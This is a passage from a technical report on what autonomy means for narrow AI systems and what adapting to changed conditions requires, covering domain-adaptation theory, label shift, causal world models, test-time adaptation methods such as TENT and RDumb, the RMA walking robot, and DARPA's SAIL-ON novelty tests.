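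Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the set of features an observer chooses to consider, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. The family sees only temperatures and times, so to them the learning thermostat changes its rules. An engineer who can see the learning program may say that the thermostat follows one fixed rule for updating its stored numbers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to their paper, uses this difference to argue that if the designer can see that an agent follows a table of instructions it cannot modify, the agent is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

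The European Union's AI Act also treats the two properties separately. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory text explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and adaptiveness as the ability to learn while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a locked mammography program can be an AI system under the Act. Legislators have good reason to make it optional, since a law covering only systems that change themselves would leave out most of the narrow systems that already affect people.

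Even Russell and Norvig did not always combine autonomy with adaptation. According to Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, their 1995 textbook listed operating autonomously and adapting to change as separate characteristics of an agent.

### Choosing one's own ends

Philosophers often use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, follows Immanuel Kant's idea of giving oneself the law, which means deciding for oneself what to pursue. A self-driving car does not do this, because its makers have decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another.

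Many writers on the long-term risks of AI hold that no rational machine could be autonomous in this sense. They argue that a rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its final goal. Giving up the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent would never choose to. Totschnig replies that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, which changes as it learns. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would eventually have to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. He concludes that a general AI might change its final goal, but he does not claim that anyone can build such a system today.

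The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that machines may change their goals but disagrees about what this has to do with autonomy. Dennis points out that no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so an agent might change its goal by accident. Many systems also don't always look for the best possible action, and may settle for one that is good enough or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected payoff. The argument that a goal can never change depends on the agent being a perfect reasoner.

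Dennis also doubts that a fixed goal rules out full autonomy. A machine whose permanent goal was to serve humanity might make paper clips for a while, judge that there were enough, and turn to something else. Most people would probably call it autonomous, although its ultimate goal never changed. A goal as simple as making paper clips leaves much less room for such choices. So the disagreement is partly about how broad a fixed goal must be before pursuing it involves choosing ends as well as means.

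No narrow system in this report chooses its own goals. But a system can fail to pursue its developers' goal even if the goal it learned never changes, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. So a guarantee that a machine's goal will never change is useful only if the machine learned the right goal.

### Two cases that divide the accounts

The accounts conflict on whether two kinds of system are autonomous. One is a locked system that performs very well without supervision, such as a driverless taxi. The other is a system that rewrites its own program but pursues a purpose set by people.

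| Account | Is the locked taxi autonomous? | Is the self-rewriting system autonomous? | Practical question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, BSI | Yes, to a high degree | It depends on how much people are involved | Does someone need to be on duty? |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, but not adaptable | Yes, if it also acts without a stimulus | Can its rules change after testing? |
| Russell and Norvig | Only slightly, once it stops learning | Increasingly, as it gains experience | What happens if the designers' assumptions are wrong? |
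| Tan | No | Yes | Who may change its behaviour, and with what checks? |
| Kriuk | No, it is narrow | More so, if it needs fewer human changes | How much work will it take to keep it running? |
| ISO/IEC | No | No, unless it can change its domain or goal | Can it leave the use that people approved? |
| Totschnig | No | No | Can people rely on its purpose staying the same? |

Much of the conflict over the taxi is about the word "autonomous", since everyone can agree that the taxi drives by itself and cannot retrain itself. The remaining disagreement is about how far good preparation can replace the ability to change. Russell and Norvig accept that an agent with complete knowledge of its environment would not need to learn, but they call such agents fragile. For a task whose conditions hardly vary, a locked system may be enough, and letting it rewrite itself would add risk for little benefit.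 On public roads, where new hazards keep appearing, someone has to be able to revise the system, whether or not it counts as autonomous.

The disagreement over the self-rewriting system is harder to settle. Totschnig would say that it lacks full autonomy because people chose its purpose. Tan regards human control of the purpose as a requirement and compares it to a passenger choosing the destination, which the passenger would still do in a car that could drive anywhere. Tan's position is more useful for narrow systems because people build them for a particular purpose, and a fraud filter that changed its own purpose would be defective.

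The ISO/IEC definition is more useful as a warning than as a description of these systems. If a supplier says its product is autonomous in that sense, the buyer should ask why anyone would want a narrow system to be able to change its own purpose.

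## What a system must know in order to adapt

Letting a system revise its own behaviour does little good if the system has no information about what the new behaviour should be, and a better algorithm cannot make up for that missing information. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what adaptation requires.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a packing plant trains a camera system to sort ripe fruit from unripe, then starts handling a new variety whose fruit are all either green or yellow. The yellow fruit may be ripe and the green unripe, or the reverse. Photographs of the new fruit would be identical in either case.

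Every answer that is correct in one world is wrong in the other, so a rule that sorts 70% of the fruit correctly in one sorts 30% correctly in the other. Because the two accuracies always add up to 100%, no method can do better than 50% in both, which is the accuracy of a coin toss. A million more photographs or a larger network would not change this.

A worker could cut open some of the fruit and label it ripe or unripe. Feedback, such as complaints from shops about unripe deliveries, would also help. An engineer could also assume that this variety turns from green to yellow as it ripens. This assumption requires no new data, but if it is false, the system will sort every fruit wrongly.

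### A ceiling on the error in new conditions

Most changes are less extreme, and the old rule keeps some of its value. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly it can do. They call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target. For any rule h in the class of rules that the system can learn,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

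D is the largest difference between source and target in how often a pair of rules from the class disagrees. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. Estimating D from samples adds to the bound a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree at most D more often in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus D, plus the errors of h* in both conditions.

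Suppose the cow and camel classifier can learn only the background rule or the shape rule. The background rule has a source error of 5%. The two rules disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 86% of the photographs from the region where the backgrounds are reversed, so D is 72 percentage points. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time in both places, so λ is 20%. The limit for the background rule is 5 + 72 + 20 = 97%, close to its actual error of 95%. The limit for the shape rule is 10 + 72 + 20 = 102%, which excludes no possible error rate, although the rule's actual error is 10%.

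Engineers can measure the source error with the training labels and estimate D from unlabelled inputs alone. For a large class of rules, they estimate D by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in the earlier test for lasting changes. If the best classifier of a suitable kind is right 55% of the time, D is about 0.10, and if it is always right, D is 1.

Measuring λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes an error on the target. The unlabelled photographs show that the two rules now contradict each other 86% of the time, but not which rule is right. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that has to work for a new user. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of everyone's mail, and the new user considers them spam but the earlier users wanted them. If newsletters look the same to everyone, no single rule can suit both the new user and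 the earlier ones, so λ is at least 30%, but this can't be detected from the mail without labels.

### Assumptions that are not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift, in which the correct answer for each input stays the same, is not enough to make adaptation possible, even with either a small D or a small λ. For any method, given any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, there are cases in which it has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time. The bound shows that a small D and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

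Their construction for a small D uses another pair of worlds. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points on a finely divided line, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points between them. Simple rules can hardly tell the two sets apart, so D is tiny. The answer for every training input is no, while the answers for the new inputs are all yes in one world and all no in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because it only concerns inputs that occur in both sets, and here there are none. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly either.

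Reweighting the training examples to resemble the new inputs can therefore greatly reduce a system's error or greatly increase it. In an example adapted from the same paper, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the correct answer is yes except between 70 and 90. The system can learn only rules that answer yes below some cut-off and no above it. Ordinary training chooses a cut-off of 70, which is wrong only for inputs above 90. In use, every input is above 90, so reweighting moves the cut-off to 100 and the system answers yes to all of them. This cuts its error from 100% to zero if yes is still correct for those inputs, but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct answer has changed to no, and the system has the same data in both cases.

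Methods that look for features with the same distribution in old and new conditions have a similar weakness. Suppose the old and new photographs each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the system learns features that group the new cats with the old dogs and the new dogs with the old cats. The two distributions match perfectly, and the classifier labels every old photograph correctly but every new one incorrectly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which many such methods fully achieve their training objective but perform arbitrarily badly in the new conditions.

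Stronger assumptions make guarantees possible. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) considers the case where correct answers stay the same and no input is more than twice as common in use as in training. The error rate in use is then at most twice the rate under training conditions, so 1% can become at most 2%. If some inputs are a hundred times as common in use, the same reasoning allows 1% to become 100%.

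Even with strong assumptions, adaptation can require an impossible amount of data. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. By their formula, for black-and-white images of only 10 × 10 pixels, the worst case requires almost a thousand trillion examples for a 90% chance of an error of at most 10%. Real tasks are usually easier because similar inputs tend to have the same answer. Under a suitable version of that assumption, Ben-David gives a guarantee for a simple method that copies the answer of the most similar training example.

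### A change that a system can correct without labels

Under label shift, a single assumption can replace new labels altogether. Take the earlier detector, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In its original population, where 10% of patients had the disease, it raised alarms on 13.5% of cases. It now raises them on 5.85%. If π is the new share of patients with the disease, alarms come from 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy:

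0.0585 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

Engineers have learned, without diagnosing any new patients, that the disease rate has fallen to 1%. They can then correct the model's individual predictions. The starting odds of disease have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so a patient whom the model gives a 50% chance of disease now has a chance of about 8%.

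*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this calculation to any number of outcomes by solving one equation for each possible prediction. The method works even with a biased or inaccurate model, provided that the change is a pure label shift, every outcome that occurs now also occurred in training, and the model's predictions differ enough between outcomes for the equations to have a unique solution. A detector that flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate would fail the last condition, and the formula would divide by zero.

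The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. With 10,000 cases, chance variation in the number of alarms gives the 1% estimate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. An error in the specificity can matter more. If the specificity is really 96%, the same alarm rate implies a disease rate of 2.2%, and if it is 94%, the formula gives a negative number.

Concept shift would make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that 10% of patients are still sick, but most now have a new form of the disease that leaves their scans looking healthy. The correct answer for many healthy-looking scans has changed. If the detector now flags only 13.5% of sick patients, the number of alarms is the same as before:

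| Among 10,000 patients | The disease is rarer | The disease looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 1,000 |
| Alarms on sick patients | 90 | 135 |
| Alarms on healthy patients | 495 | 450 |
| All alarms | 585 | 585 |
| Sick patients without an alarm | 10 | 865 |

The formula gives a disease rate of 1% in both cases. To find out which explanation is right, a hospital must diagnose some patients, and its choice of patients matters. Among patients with an alarm, 15% are sick if the disease is rarer and 23% if it looks different, a difference that is easy to miss in a small sample. Among patients without an alarm, the shares are 0.1% and 9.2%. A hospital that follows up only alarms never examines this second group, but if the disease looks different, a thorough examination of 50 of them would find at least one sick patient with a probability of more than 99%.

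### Why wide adaptability requires a causal model

Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between the assumptions of label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues point out that label shift suits diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of coughing patients have flu, but flu causes coughing as often as before. A model based on the assumption of covariate shift would keep the old probability that a coughing patient has flu, and so underestimate the number of cases.

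Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether a system needs causal knowledge to adapt or whether such knowledge only helps. A causal model specifies which variables directly cause which others, and how likely each value of a variable is, given the values of its causes. It can therefore predict what will happen if someone changes a variable from outside, for example by giving every patient a drug.

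"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes nearly the best decisions after every change in a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from its decisions. When the agent's regret (how far its average outcome falls short of the best possible) is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it. With no regret, the reconstruction is exact for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which some cause never affects the average outcome. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after such changes.

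The theorem relies on demanding assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment that determines its score, just as a classifier's label does not change the scan it describes. The best decision must depend on the conditions, because otherwise one fixed answer would always work. The agent must also perform well after changes to any variable that affects the outcome, including variables it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of these changes. The agent is told what each change is, which makes its task easier, so the result also applies to agents that must work out the change themselves.

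The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a program decides whether to treat everyone on a ward for an infection. Treating an infected patient gains a point and treating a healthy one loses a point, so the program should treat if more than half are infected. An observer wants to know what share p of patients remain infected after taking a certain drug, but sees only the program's decisions. The observer describes a series of wards in which a fraction q of the patients have taken the drug and the rest are certainly infected. The best decision switches when

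qp + (1 − q) = 0.5

If the program switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.2. If it switches at q = 0.833 when the first group has not taken the drug, then 40% of those patients are infected, so the drug halves the infection rate. The observer learns this causal effect without seeing any patient data. A program with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure for each variable to recover the whole model.

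One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot learn by making random decisions and watching the results, so to decide well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system needs similar knowledge to adapt to such a change.

Most narrow systems face a much smaller set of changes, so the theorem does not imply that they need a full causal model. A detector that only has to cope with a changing disease rate needs to know its sensitivity, its specificity and how many alarms it has raised. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require less causal knowledge, but still some. The theorem also applies only to adaptation without retraining, so a system that can collect labels in the new conditions may learn what it did not know before.

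The theorem also does not imply that more training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit several models, an agent, like the fruit sorter, cannot learn from those data alone which one is correct.

### Extensions and objections

Richens and Everitt assume that decisions do not affect the environment, which excludes most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption, so the result also applies to, for example, a robot that moves through a factory and transforms its products.

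Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue many different goals rather than agents that face many changes. They proved that an agent's choices reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of successive subgoals in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. Raising n to 5,001 lowers this limit to about 0.01. But if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

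This later theorem shows what an agent must know to pursue new goals in an environment whose rules never change, so it is less relevant to distribution shift than it may seem. It also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which means that no mistake is irreversible.

Both theorems by Richens and his colleagues assume that an agent performs well in every case they consider. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance, and allows for agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything. The proof turns predictions into bets between two options. If the options succeed with probabilities of 80% and 20%, an agent that loses 7.5% of the best possible success rate must be choosing the worse one 10% of the time. With probabilities of 51% and 49%, it could choose the worse one every time and lose less than 4%. Good performance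 therefore requires an agent to learn only the distinctions that substantially affect its success. Even perfect performance does not require it to know how a patient who received one treatment would have fared under another.

Agents that cannot observe everything also need memory. Nayebi proves that they must remember enough to distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. For example, a self-driving car may have to remember that it skidded a minute ago, because the road ahead looks the same whether it is wet or icy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies what an agent must retain from its past, not only how it maps tasks to actions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that maintains probabilities for both the current state and the set of conditions it is in, so it can act without being certain what has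 changed.

These theorems show what information an agent's behaviour must contain, but engineers may not need to build in an explicit causal graph. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without such a graph on matched data. The graph made no difference to error in unfamiliar conditions when the models could observe everything, but it helped when they could observe only part of the environment and when the layout changed. The paper also concludes that learning robust causal structure from low-level sensors, with few opportunities to intervene, is "practically intractable". An agent may therefore need causal knowledge that it cannot realistically acquire by itself.

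### Requirements for adaptation

Together, these results imply four requirements, which the warehouse robot can illustrate. Suppose 20 beams are bent each month, and the robot finds 19 of them in full light but only 12 after the owner dims the lamps.

1. A signal that something has changed. The fall from 19 reports to 12 is one, though a light meter would give an earlier and clearer one. If only the correct answers change and the inputs stay the same, the signal has to come from labels, from the consequences of errors or from a person who knows about the change.

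2. Feedback that tells candidate explanations apart. The fall could mean that fewer beams are bent or that the robot misses more of them. Since the supervisor sees only reported beams, an inspector has to check some that the robot passed. The number of explanations also matters, since a yes-or-no answer can do no better than halve the list in every case. Guaranteeing a choice among 1,000 candidates takes at least ten answers, even if every answer is reliable.

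3. Structure that stays stable. A bent beam has the same shape in dim light, so the robot may need to relearn only how brightness affects its photographs. The fewer parts of a model have to change, the less data it needs. Suppose that a cause and its effect each have ten possible values and only the frequencies of the cause change. A model that stores the cause separately from the way it produces the effect has nine numbers to relearn. A model that stores them the other way round may have to relearn 99. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor in such cases.

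4. Enough time and safe trials to learn. If the robot needs 200 checked beams and an inspector can check 20 a night, it will take ten nights to adapt. If the lighting changes every week, the correction will always come too late. The trials must also be ones that the owner can afford to see fail. The robot can practise on photographs of a beam that everyone knows is bent, but it cannot learn which beams are dangerous by waiting for shelves to collapse.

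## Training for change in advance and adapting in operation

The warehouse robot's developers could avoid the ten-night wait by training it in many kinds of light before it starts work, or by giving it a way to adjust within seconds as it drives. The first approach depends on guessing the right range of conditions, while the second needs a signal that indicates which adjustments improve the robot's behaviour.

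### Varied simulation

Developers often train robots in simulators, where a fall does no damage, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation addresses the mismatch by randomly varying the simulator throughout training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that, with enough variety in training, the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation". They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter.

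For a robot that acts, developers choose a range of simulator settings ξ, such as friction and mass, and look for the policy π with the best average result:

maximise over π: average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

Engineers still need an accurate simulator when they use domain randomisation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that they usually build a simulator close to the real robot and calibrate it before they randomise its settings, so that the random versions cover the conditions the robot will meet.

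Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RMA* that the drawback is excessive caution. A robot that cannot tell ice from concrete has to walk on concrete as if it might be ice.

### Worst-case training

A good average can hide very poor results in a rare condition. Worst-case training, which researchers call distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the parameters θ that do best under the least favourable distribution Q in a set U:

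min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ; x, y)]

For each candidate model, the inner step finds the distribution that gives the highest average loss. The outer step chooses the model for which this highest loss is lowest.

Suppose the developer of the cow and camel classifier puts two regions in U: the original one, where the background matches the label in 95% of photographs, and the one with reversed backgrounds. The background rule's worst error is 95% and the shape rule's is 10%, so worst-case training selects the shape rule. This raises the error in the original region from 5% to 10%. Now suppose the developer expects only small changes and includes only regions where the background matches the label in 91% to 95% of photographs. The background rule's worst error is then 9%, so training selects the background rule. If the classifier later meets the reversed backgrounds, it is wrong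 95% of the time, the same as without worst-case training.

In practice, U often contains every distribution within a distance r of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues, who proved that the excess error of an ordinary model is limited by its distance from the new conditions, also prove a limit for worst-case training:

excess error ≤ L × (distance from U to the new conditions) + C(r) + a remainder

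U is the set of conditions within a distance r of the training data. If the new conditions lie inside U, their distance from U is zero. If they are at a distance of 5 from the training data and r is 3, their distance from U is 2. If r is too small, U may leave out the real change. Increasing r also increases C(r), the performance the model loses in ordinary conditions when it is trained for a wider range.

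Choosing r well therefore requires some knowledge of how conditions will change. Li and colleagues compare worst-case training with robust satisficing. In robust satisficing, the developer sets an acceptable loss for the training conditions, and the method limits how fast the loss can grow as conditions move away from them. Worst-case training has the better guarantee if the developer knows the size of the change but not its direction, but satisficing can have a better guarantee if the developer knows the direction and greatly underestimates the size.

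One example is a company that knows demand for its goods will rise but not by how much. Both satisficing and worst-case training lead it to order more in advance, which avoids expensive emergency orders. Satisficing cost less when advance orders were cheap and the company had badly underestimated demand. Its advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and worst-case training eventually did better if the company had overestimated demand.

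### Broad pretraining

Developers can also pretrain a large model on very varied data, without choosing a range of changes, and then fine-tune it by training it further on the task they need. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a larger and more broadly trained image classifier did better on distorted photographs. Varied data are more likely to include something similar to the new conditions, but developers may not know which conditions the data cover. The fine-tuning data are also usually narrow, and recent tests of robots built this way, described below, found large drops in performance when conditions changed.

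### Adjusting a classifier without labels

A classifier in use usually receives new inputs without the correct answers. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to update the classifier without labels. The method starts with a trained network and a batch of unlabelled images, such as 64 photographs taken in fog.

Inside the network, each feature x passes through a normalisation step:

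x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned values that rescale and shift the result. TENT recalculates μ and σ from the new batch. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather, but an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in fog. A value of 8 in fog is one standard deviation above average, but using the clear-weather figures would put it half a standard deviation below.

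TENT also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A prediction of 70% cat and 30% dog has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so reducing entropy makes the network more confident. This can improve accuracy because confident predictions are more often right. The network outputs its predictions for the current batch, and the new γ and β take effect from the next one.

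On severely distorted photographs from CIFAR-10, TENT reduced the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of the gain came from recalculating the averages and standard deviations, which by itself reduced the error to 17.3%. On distorted ImageNet photographs, the error was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% with TENT. A network trained in advance on adversarial noise had an error of 50.2%.

TENT can also make a model worse. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits had to read photographs of house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. If most predictions are wrong, making them more confident mainly reinforces the mistakes. Another method that could also use the original labelled digits reduced the error to 38.7%. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, TENT reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

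### Collapse over long periods

Repeated updates can move a network towards giving every image the same answer with complete confidence, a useless solution that has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested for this with runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. One distortion gradually replaced another, as when fog turns to rain. They chose combinations of distortions that kept an unadapted network's accuracy roughly constant, so a lasting decline in an adapting network's accuracy had to come from the updates rather than from harder images.

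The table gives the average accuracy at three levels of difficulty. The EATA method discourages parameters from moving far from their original values.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated averages only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

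All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. The exception was EATA, but on a different type of network, a vision transformer, it too did worse, scoring 38.5% at the medium level compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Recalculating the averages did not cause a collapse, because it starts afresh with every batch and so errors cannot accumulate. Resetting the network gives larger updates some of the same protection. The researchers' own method, RDumb, restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches (64,000 images) and scored 50.2% on the vision transformer.

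The problem had not shown up in shorter tests. On the usual test, a version of EATA without the restraint on its parameters scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for an unadapted network. At the medium level of the longer test, the same version scored 1.1%.

A reset also discards what the network has learned about current conditions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a large fall in accuracy immediately after each reset. It also finds long-term decline on other kinds of shift, such as changes in image style. The same decline occurs in newer methods that use a slowly changing copy of the network as a teacher, although the teacher should in theory have prevented it.

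Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset a network only when its predictions became concentrated in fewer classes than had recently been normal. They restored the layers nearest the output, and restored more layers if the concentration was severe. They added this to ROID, a method that already mixes some of the original parameters back into the network. At the hard level, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% alone, 15.4% with resets at fixed intervals and 22.2% with selective resets. When the length of each distortion was unpredictable, fixed resets reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets increased it to 21.6%.

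A network without labels cannot distinguish collapse from a batch that really contains only a few classes, so it may reset unnecessarily. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, these unnecessary resets improved long-term accuracy, perhaps because networks learn poorly from unbalanced batches. Their method still misclassifies almost four out of five images at the hard level. Resets protect a network from damage caused by its own updates, but they cannot recover information that a severe distortion has removed from an image.

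### Inferring hidden conditions from movement

A walking robot has better information than an image classifier because each step tests the ground and the robot's own body. If a joint is commanded to turn 10 degrees but turns only 7, a heavy load or deep mud may be the cause. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method developed by Kumar and colleagues, uses such differences to adjust how a 12 kg, four-legged robot walks.

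The researchers train it entirely in simulation. The simulator first supplies 17 numbers that describe hidden conditions, including friction, load and the strength of each motor. An encoder condenses them into eight numbers, called z, for the walking policy, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so the researchers then train another network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last half second of movements and commands. The simulator provides the correct z for this training. The simulated robot walks using the module's own imperfect estimates, so the training data include the unusual positions that the module's mistakes lead to. The steering program that learned from a skilled driver was not trained on the results of its own mistakes.

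In operation, the module updates its estimate of z ten times a second. The policy runs 100 times a second, using the latest estimate and the robot's current state to set target positions for 12 joints. No parameters change, so RMA is a locked model that adapts its behaviour.

Kumar and colleagues tested several policies in simulations with slightly wider ranges of conditions than in training and more frequent changes.

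| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Estimates the physical conditions directly | 56.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Receives the true conditions from the simulator | 76.2% |

RMA came within three percentage points of a policy that knew the true conditions. Estimating friction, load and motor strength directly worked less well. A heavier load and a weaker motor can have similar effects on a leg, and the robot does not need to distinguish them if the same response suits both.

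The real robot walked on sand and mud and through tall vegetation without a failure. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and descended steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training had included no stairs. It could also carry 12 kg, twice the largest load in training, with a high success rate. These results come from few trials, only five for each indoor test. Larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on the stairs or rocks that blocked several legs, sometimes made the robot fall. It has no camera, so it can detect a hole only by stepping into it. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet, so RMA still depends on conditions prepared in advance, though it makes better use of them.

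### Learning within a few trials

RMA estimates the kinds of conditions that its designers chose. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), describes an agent called AdA that can discover unfamiliar rules by experiment. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world of coloured objects. In one task, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a purple cube, but the agent may not know this rule in advance.

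Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. AdA chooses its next action based on the view in front of it, its goal, and a record of its past observations, actions and rewards. Only the memory changes during use. AdA learned to use this memory because training gave it up to six trials at each task, so what it discovered in an early trial could help it get more reward in later ones. The training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion.

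AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks when given more trials. None of these tasks had occurred in training, but they came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the result measures adaptation to new tasks of a familiar kind. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved at about the same pace as human players, who had to cope with lag. It failed at one task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training.

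Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than otherwise identical agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was especially clear on the tasks where the agents scored worst.

*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) combines preparation with adaptation. Yoon and Seo first train a controller on expert demonstrations and on cheaper ones from novices or imperfect programs, giving more weight to examples that resemble the experts'. In operation, the controller learns from its own experience in the same way, but only after it detects a shift, because constant updates could make it worse at what it already does well. The combination outperformed the methods they compared it with, but they tested it only in simulation and designed it for covariate shift.

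### Changes that the designers did not know about

In most of these experiments, the people who designed the system also chose the changes. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) argued for agents that can revise their own expertise after sudden, lasting changes that their designers did not foresee. His example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. Elsewhere, kelp might foul its propellers, rocks might distort its sonar, or chemicals from a volcanic vent might damage its batteries.

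A radically autonomous vehicle would carry out its mission, check whether events match its expectations, work out the cause of any mismatch and correct the part of its knowledge that was wrong. If it kept veering to the right, for example, it would have to determine whether the cause was a current or a misaligned propeller, because each requires a different correction.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on this problem from 2019 to 2023 in a programme called SAIL-ON. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams designed agents while six others invented changes, or "novelties", and kept them secret. The tests included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly platform, which keeps the simulator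 and its novelties separate from agent development.

The programme eventually settled on eight types of novelty, illustrated here with chess:

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by choice | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act by choice | The opponent uses new openings |
| Actions | How others behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
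| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How an action affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | Conditions that do not depend on a particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What others are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
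| Events | A series of changes that nobody directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

In each trial, the agent started under normal conditions, and a change then arrived without warning. A baseline agent that had no way of handling novelty faced the same sequence. The evaluators used two ratios to compare their performance P:

novelty reaction performance = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

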